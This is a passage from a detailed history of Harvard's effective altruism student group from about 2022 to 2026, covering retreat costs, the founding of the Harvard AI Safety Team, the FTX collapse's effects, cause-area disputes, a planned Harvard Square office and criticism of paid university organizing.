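This comes closer to persuasion than Flidr and Aung's advice to make students an offer and leave them free to decline it. Levin's original text, which Scott and Wall-Feng quoted, recommended a "structured vulnerable/emotional thing" and insisted that this was not tricking or manipulating people. He thought a retreat helped students live by values they already had. But an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a student had acted on their own values or picked up those of the people they spent the weekend with. Levin later edited the post to recommend a structured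 "social reflection activity" instead, and by then he no longer endorsed much of it.

His evidence was also weak, because effective altruism conferences mostly attract people who have stayed involved, so he was unlikely to hear from students who went on a retreat and then lost interest. One commenter said that retreats had given him connections but hadn't made him much more motivated or ambitious, and asked whether a series of one-to-one walks could provide most of the benefit. Levin thought walks were the closest substitute on campus, but not nearly as good, even for the same amount of organizers' time.

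### What the spring retreat cost

Levin used that spring's Harvard retreat as an example. Fifty people registered and about 32 came. They arrived on a Friday evening and played board games. On Saturday they went on hikes in the morning, and in the afternoon they could attend workshops on subjects such as AI policy and forecasting or take one-to-one walks. In the evening they held Hamming circles, in which a few people spend about 20 minutes on each person's problem in turn, and then relaxed around a hot tub and fire pit. Sunday ended with a session on careers.

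Levin estimated that the organizers spent 10 to 12 hours booking the venue, writing to attendees and planning the programme. By Flidr and Aung's benchmark, the retreat had to do as much good as 10 to 12 one-to-one conversations to justify that time. That is a low standard for a weekend with 32 people, but the estimate excludes the weekend itself, and Levin admitted that the organizers already had workshops almost ready.

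This was almost certainly the retreat that Scott and Wall-Feng later criticized for its cost. They described a 2022 weekend for Arete fellows and the university-wide group at Essex Woods, a venue about an hour north of campus that charged around $5,000 a night. They mentioned Hamming circles, a hot tub and a feedback form with a question about how uncomfortable the spending had made people feel. In a comment, tlevin quoted the same question from the spring retreat's form. He also said the retreat centre had provided food, and Cvent's listing for event planners, *Essex Woods Meeting and Retreat Center*, includes both catering and a hot tub.

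Two nights at the venue would have cost about $10,000, or a little over $300 for each of the 32 people who came. Levin guessed, without much confidence, that 5 to 10 percent of people at a retreat make a major change in their priorities, such as going from finding effective altruism an interesting way to think about climate policy to being alarmed about existential risk. At that rate, between 1.6 and 3.2 of the 32 would have changed priorities, at a venue cost of $3,125 to $6,250 per change. If half of them would have made the same change anyway, the cost of each change due to the retreat doubles.

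Scott and Wall-Feng compared the cost with a figure they attributed to GiveWell, that $10,000 given to the charity Malaria Consortium could save five lives. That is $2,000 a life, which is a low estimate. At $5,000 a life, a figure people often quote for GiveWell's top charities, $10,000 would save two lives. The comparison is striking at either price because HCEA's own introductory course taught students to think this way.

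However, the cost of saving a life does not affect whether the retreat was worth it. To match the donation, each person who changed course would have to do as much extra good as $3,125 to $6,250 given to the same charity. A graduate who started giving away $6,000 a year would do that in about a year. The result depends much more on whether the retreat changed anyone and whether the change lasted, and the organizers published no follow-up. It also depends on what people changed to, since someone who doubts that students can do much about existential risk would put little value on the kind of change Levin described.

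Levin compared the spending to what companies spend on recruitment. Some problems, he told Scott and Wall-Feng, are "much more talent-constrained than money-constrained", and AI safety was an extreme case because so few people worked on it. Another $10,000 would do little for a field that can't find researchers, so the question was how to use money to recruit them. He guessed that several people had joined the movement because of a retreat. Shuman, the Arete co-chair, said that $1,000 would be well spent if it led five promising people to do AI safety research instead of other AI research. That is $200 a person, much less than any cost per person the Essex Woods figures support.

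The argument is strongest if the money could not have gone to malaria instead. Open Philanthropy paid for its organizer fellowship from a budget for improving the long-term future, so money saved by cutting a retreat would not automatically have gone to mosquito nets. But the foundation set the size of that budget, and it also supported global health.

Organizers were already worried about how the spending looked. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, warned that people often saw the movement's spending as wasteful and self-serving, though he thought it was probably very good overall. He thanked Marka Ellertson, later HCEA's president, and a former Arete leader for their comments. Levin used his feedback form to check for discomfort with the spending, and 18 people gave an average rating of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. One person answered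 9 but praised the planning and suggested adding daily Covid tests, and Levin later agreed that this person had quite possibly misread the scale. The low average is only mildly reassuring, as he acknowledged, because his respondents had accepted a free weekend away. Students who disliked the idea had probably stayed at home.

### A separate team for AI safety

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) was the most lasting result of this period and grew out of effective altruist outreach. Organizers spent a semester handing out copies of *The Precipice*, running reading groups on existential risk and hosting weekly dinners. In spring 2022, Davies and Pollack started a team for students who had become interested in AI safety through this outreach. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They emailed people individually, and nearly everyone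 they invited joined. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022) gives the earlier outreach much of the credit. Davies presumably wrote it, since it is in the first person and thanks Pollack.

The founders kept the team separate because they thought it could attract people who were not drawn to effective altruism. A student can find AI safety fascinating as a technical problem, or want to prevent an AI catastrophe, without caring how to compare charities. HAIST's organizers therefore emphasized research and said little about existential risk in general.

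Zabel had similar reasons for wanting to fund such groups. Most people already think human extinction would be terrible, she argued, so they don't need a philosophical argument before trying to prevent it. She also thought an AI safety group could pay its organizers well without looking hypocritical, because people associate AI with high salaries and the group doesn't claim to have found the best use of money. Paying organizers well was more likely to make HCEA look hypocritical.

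HAIST met for dinner on Monday evenings. Members did not have to prepare, which made it easier to attend. They spent about half of each two-hour meeting silently reading research papers, so everyone had done the reading before discussing them. HCEA's introductory course now works in much the same way, and its organizers may have got the idea from HAIST.

By the summer the team had at least 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. The founders only admitted people who were already considering such a career, so this is weak evidence of HAIST's influence. They also acknowledged the risk that students they interested in AI might go on to help build dangerous systems.

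The two groups had separate names and pitches but shared many people. Pollack had a grant to organize effective altruism, and Levin directed HAIST's governance programmes. According to the announcement, the team would not have happened without Pollack, Levin and Jurkovic. HCEA had no AI safety programme of its own, yet Jurkovic guessed that more of its members worked on AI than on any other problem. HAIST's first funding came from the funder Worldline and from Juan Gil, who had also advised Levin on his retreat post. The later grant for its office went through CEA.

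That autumn HAIST expanded quickly together with MIT AI Alignment, a similar group. Their introductory course attracted more than 230 applicants and enrolled about 130 of them in 13 reading groups, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022). The course was about three times the size of that semester's Arete Fellowship, but it drew on two universities and also took graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. More than a dozen organizers each worked over ten hours a week, several close to full time, and almost all the discussion leaders had done AI safety research.

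About 60 of the 130 participants were still attending near the end of the course, whereas nearly all of Casper's fellows had finished theirs. The organizers said that dropout was much higher at MIT, where the group had no office and started later in the semester. They also thought they had taken too long to reach the technical material. Many participants' favourite subject was interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many people had dropped out.

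The smaller programmes retained people better. Fourteen of the 15 students who started a course on AI governance stayed. Levin and Jeyapragasan also organized two retreats, which drew 85 people in total. Several told the organizers they were now significantly more likely to pursue careers in AI safety or related fields. The Harvard Crimson reported that by the following spring HAIST had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and about 50 more students in its course.

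Open Philanthropy continued to support the team after the first office grant. In October 2024 it recommended $1.17 million for the running costs of the Harvard and MIT groups, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. By then HAIST had become the AI Safety Student Team.

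## The group after the FTX collapse, 2022 to 2026

FTX was a company through which people bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous example of earning to give. According to The Yale Herald's *The Future Fund Runs Out*, he was an MIT student considering a career in animal welfare when William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, told him he could do more for animals by going into finance and donating the money. Fortune (2022) reported that his wealth was once estimated at $22 billion or more and that he promised to give it all away. One of his charities, the FTX Future Fund, paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects. It had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned the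 same day and said they would probably be unable to pay the grants they had promised. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his trading firm, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year after the bankruptcy.

### FTX money at Harvard

By late July 2022 the Future Fund had announced a grant to at least one Harvard organizer, Fiona Pollack, who already had $75,000 from Open Philanthropy. The new grant of $30,000 was to pay her salary for six months while she supported Harvard students who wanted to work on the world's most pressing problems. It is unclear whether she received all of it or had to return any. FTX's lawyers later listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and tried to recover the larger ones first, so $30,000 would have been a low priority.

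No grant from the fund to HCEA is known, but there may have been one, because details are available for only some of the 262 grants. The group may have benefited indirectly, since the fund gave CEA $13.94 million for general costs, including its support for student groups. Joshua Greene, HCEA's faculty adviser in 2023, also received $250,000 from the fund, but it was for testing an online quiz meant to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans.

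Open Philanthropy's money did not come from Bankman-Fried, which probably explains why the group could carry on after the collapse.

### The group in spring 2023

When Scott and Wall-Feng visited the following spring, HCEA was running its usual programme. It is impossible to tell from their figures whether the FTX collapse had shrunk the group, because there is no earlier count to compare with Jurkovic's guess of 20 to 50 regular participants, and the 40 or so Arete fellows of autumn 2022 had joined before the collapse. The board was smaller than in 2014, but it could have shrunk before the collapse.

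In December 2022, a month after FTX's bankruptcy, Jurkovic suggested that people who wanted to build effective altruist groups consider going to a university other than Harvard, because plenty of people there were already doing great things. In March 2023, another student told the *New Yorker* that effective altruism was "a huge trend on campus, seeping into everything".

Organizers at Yale noticed more of a change. One board member told The Yale Herald that recruitment had become harder, although the organizers insisted membership had not fallen. Yale's group dropped its more advanced course in autumn 2023. It had also lost an office overlooking the New Haven Green, and members now met in a basement. The Herald's writer connected the move with Bankman-Fried but did not establish why the office closed or the course ended.

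HCEA continued to run its own second course. *The Precipice Fellowship*, a page on the group's website, invited students in any year and subject to spend seven weeks that autumn studying existential risk. Fellows did all the reading in the first hour of each two-hour meeting. The course leader, Nick Gabrieli, had been one of Harvard's three University Organizer Fellows the previous autumn, so the group still got some benefit from Open Philanthropy's investment in organizers.

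Even a clear fall in the group's numbers would be hard to attribute to FTX alone. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, which brought worries about AI into the mainstream. Early in 2023 the movement also faced scandals over racism and sexual harassment. Students could have stayed away that spring for any of several reasons, and some may have joined because of AI.

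### A dispute over cause areas

Zazie Huml, a board member who led HCEA's global health work, thought the group had cared far too little about poverty. Huml told Scott and Wall-Feng that the group had no major initiative in global health or international development when Huml joined, although these were two of the five main topics in the Arete Fellowship. Only a couple of people worked on animal rights. Huml recalled that the group "was only focused on longtermism and AI", and Huml spent the autumn of 2022 thinking it wasn't their community.

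Jurkovic replied that HCEA tried not to favour any problem unfairly, and that it presented the facts and taught students how to weigh them. This didn't address Huml's point, which was about what members did. A course can explain global health fairly and still leave a student with nothing to join afterwards. Jurkovic himself guessed that more members worked on AI than on any other problem, which supports Huml's account. "Only" was probably too strong, since HCEA had no AI safety programme of its own and the work went on in separate groups such as HAIST.

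The interest in AI predated both ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX. In July 2022 Jurkovic had argued online that existential risks were among the most likely causes of death for college-age people. He assumed a 50 percent chance of superhuman AI by 2045 and at least a 10 percent chance of dying if it arrived. Without showing his calculation, he put the risk of death from AI over the next few years at about 1 in 6,000. His assumptions imply a 5 percent risk by 2045, or about 1 in 460 a year if spread evenly, so he must have expected most of the danger to come later.

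Huml nearly left HCEA but stayed after another member promised them support. Huml went on to lead several global health projects, so the group's work in that area in 2023 depended heavily on Huml. One project, in partnership with a charity called the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, studied where lead exposure in poorer countries comes from. Huml said they did not fully share the movement's values but found its money and its access to experts very useful.

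### Who joined

HCEA's members and applicants also tended to be male, according to Will Nickols, who co-chaired the Arete Fellowship, though the organizers kept no demographic records. His co-chair, Daniela Shuman, said she was "the only she/her" leading a section. She blamed a "skewed pipeline", meaning that fewer women go into science, technology and philanthropy. Jurkovic made a similar point about the fields effective altruists work in.

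This is only a partial explanation, because the course was open to students of every subject and Harvard College has about as many women as men. Most applicants heard about the course from friends, and Nickols suggested that men who had taken it may have mostly told other men. Word of mouth had been one of the course's great successes in Casper's first year. Nickols thought the group was also mostly white and Asian, though no more so than Harvard as a whole.

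The scandals made these questions more urgent. In January 2023, Nick Bostrom, who had spoken for the group in 2014, apologized for a message from the 1990s in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Four of his works were on the syllabus of the Precipice Fellowship. In March, *Time* magazine interviewed seven women who said that people in effective altruist circles had harassed, coerced or assaulted them, particularly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Jurkovic told Scott and Wall-Feng that the organizers were upset by both stories and had spent time working out how to be more welcoming to women and people of colour, but he did not mention any specific changes.

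### The centre in Harvard Square

The most expensive plan of the period also failed. In May 2022, *Do you want to work in the new Boston EA office* (Ahmid and Michel 2022) announced an effective altruist centre in Harvard Square that would open in the first half of 2023. It would have had meeting rooms and event space for students from Harvard and nearby universities and, probably on a separate floor, desks for about 40 professionals. Ahmid and Michel hoped that a very good office would attract impressive people, and that students who spent time around them would be more likely to choose similar careers. HCEA would not have run the centre, but Jurkovic and Levin were among the volunteers who found the space.

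That August Open Philanthropy recommended $8,875,000 for refurbishment and a five-year lease, with room for around 50 people. Over five years, that is $35,500 per desk per year, although the money would also have paid for the student space. In *What should we call the Harvard EA office?*, Ahmid, posting as Kaleem (2022), asked for names. Jurkovic liked Earthrise, after the photograph of the Earth from the Moon. Levin preferred Apollo and advised against putting "EA" in the name, partly because it could invite accusations of hypocrisy "for getting a nice central office space while ostensibly being altruistic". He thought such critics hadn't considered how much a good office helps people work.

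CEA signed the lease and began preparing the space. According to Levin, Open Philanthropy then told CEA that the grant was under review. Levin said in spring 2023 that CEA was trying to sublet the office to recover the money. Neither organization answered Scott and Wall-Feng's questions about it.

Open Philanthropy then recommended a second grant, of $7,644,020, for the same office. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* (2023) dates the grant to April 2023. The recipient was the same organization under a new name. Open Philanthropy (2023) described this grant as following the first but did not explain whether it replaced it. Replacement seems more likely, since both grants were for a five-year lease and refurbishment, so adding them together would probably overstate the cost of the centre. In June 2024 Ahmid told someone who had asked for news three times that the plan "didn't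 pan out, unfortunately".

The review became public a few months after the FTX collapse, but neither Levin nor Ahmid connected the two. The money came from Open Philanthropy, which could have had reasons unrelated to FTX to reconsider such an expensive office.

### The case against university groups

In summer 2023 a student who had recently resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group published a long criticism of how such groups work. Columbia ran its own version of HCEA's Arete Fellowship, and the student had also talked to organizers at other selective American universities. Within three months of getting involved, the student had gone to a conference in San Francisco and then to a retreat where almost everyone thought AI safety was the most important problem. The student left the retreat agreeing, but decided months later that social pressure had been more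 persuasive than the arguments.

The former president argued that groups can end up agreeing about AI without anyone planning it. The course covers global health and animals first, then existential risk, longtermism and AI. Students who care most about the early topics may conclude that effective altruism has no place for them and leave. Those who like the later topics stay and lead the next year's discussions. Huml's experience of HCEA in autumn 2022 closely fits this description.

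The direct evidence was slight. In the last session of one Columbia course, the former president asked five fellows which problem was most pressing. Two chose global health, one chose climate change and two chose AI safety, though neither of the last two had any background in AI. The former president encouraged those two to apply for conferences and advanced courses without asking how they had reached their view, and did not follow up with the other three. The former president admitted that discussion leaders may have less influence than this suggests, because the people who stay may have thought this way before they came.

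According to this account, retreats make the problem worse. People in an unfamiliar place don't want to disagree with their hosts, and they have no time to check confident claims about subjects they don't know well, so they leave more convinced than the arguments justify. Levin had recommended retreats partly because they get people to act on ideas they had only discussed before, but the former president thought newcomers often had good reason not to act yet.

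The former president's last complaint was about pay. They had received what they called an "outrageous amount" for running the group, and said that it hadn't made them take the job more seriously and that most organizers came from wealthy families. The former president suggested paying only students who needed the money, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy had used $35 an hour as an example of a raise that could pay for itself.

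The head of CEA's university groups team said her team already shared many of these worries. One of its most common reasons for refusing to support a new group was that the organizers agreed with effective altruist ideas without understanding the arguments for and against them. She conceded that the results of retreats varied a lot, but rejected the claim that they work by weakening people's judgement, arguing that they give people time to think and let them meet others who have changed their plans. She did want students to have friends outside the movement who would argue with them afterwards. CEA had stopped paying its own stipends by default and was considering ending them, although being paid had once let her work on her group instead of taking part-time jobs.

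MacAskill suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, because otherwise it might end up "eating EA". Harvard's organizers had tried something similar a year earlier by founding HAIST, but that did not make HCEA's members much less interested in AI. Another commenter opposed a separate movement, arguing that someone who chooses AI safety by effective altruist reasoning should not have to leave EA to work on it.

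Levin withdrew most of his case for retreats on 24 August 2023. He now thought that student groups should mainly help people learn and become excellent at something the world needs, in places on campus where they would enjoy working and talking together. He attributed the change to what he thought had made HAIST successful and to the Columbia criticism, which he thought had some merit. Retreats also cost more than he had realized. He wrote that if students did hold one, it should have a clear purpose and audience, such as introducing people interested in AI policy to those already working on it in Washington, and that "workshop" would be a better name.

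The alternative was not necessarily cheaper. HAIST's grant for one year of office space was $250,000, about the cost of 25 weekends at Essex Woods. The office had whiteboards, and members could work there together every day. Xander Davies, HAIST's co-founder, thought that making the space fun had improved the team's programmes and sense of community.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Harvard EA still advertises retreats on its website. Its socials have moved from Saturday to Sunday and regularly draw people from around ten universities. The seven-week Arete Fellowship is still the usual way to join the group.

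The website presents effective altruism as an attempt to work out how we can best improve the world, and names careers and donations as ways to act on the answer. But the plan Harvard EA describes for the group is about careers, and none of its four steps involves giving money away. FTX's collapse made earning to give look much worse, but HCEA's organizers had turned towards careers years before.

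The main new programme is the Impact Research Initiative, an eight-week competition for Harvard and MIT students with a $1,500 prize. Duckson's *Harvard-MIT Impact Research Initiative Mentor Search* asked for mentors willing to give 20 hours a semester. Each mentor proposes a question and meets a team of two or three students every week. The call for mentors is for spring 2025, but the accompanying overview is for spring 2026, so the programme's start date is uncertain.

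The organizers want the research to be useful as well as educational, which is ambitious for undergraduates who have eight weeks to write a paper of about ten pages. Letting mentors choose the question makes this more realistic, because students don't lose half the time looking for one, but the subjects then depend on who volunteers. The website lists five subjects, while the Impact Research Initiative's list for mentors has twelve, with additions such as moral philosophy, relations between great powers and digital minds (software that might have experiences of its own). AI is overrepresented on both lists, but students who care most about global health or animals can now join a project straight after the introductory course, an option Huml did not have in 2022.

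UChicago EA advertises a seven-week version of the format, *Impact Research Groups*, with the same five subjects in almost the same words, so one group probably copied the other or both started from the same template. Harvard's programme fits Levin's later view that groups should help students become good at something, though there is no sign that he was involved.

HCEA's organizers do not publish a membership count, a list of leaders or a budget on the group's website, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group has grown or shrunk since 2023, or who pays for the prize. Lincoln Duckson, who directed the research programme, is the only recent leader whose role is clear.

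The group's members have changed since FTX collapsed. Shuman, Nickols and Gabrieli were in the class of 2024, and Jurkovic, Huml and Pollack were in the class of 2025. Students who were in their first year at the time of the collapse were due to graduate in spring 2026, so very few of today's undergraduates were at Harvard then. If FTX still affects recruitment, it does so through what new students have heard about effective altruism.

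Constant turnover gives organizers a reason to reach students early. *College students* (Bluhm, 2026), posted in May, listed Harvard among several universities testing an online introductory course for incoming students over the summer, before other clubs could recruit them. Princeton's organizers already had more than 130 sign-ups, but Bluhm gave no figure for Harvard. At Yale, a summer course in 2025 had led to regular attendance at weekly meetings, and a few participants soon joined the board. Bluhm was promoting the idea, which was less new than the post suggested. One of the Yale board members who spoke to The Yale Herald had taken a summer course before starting university, often joining from India.
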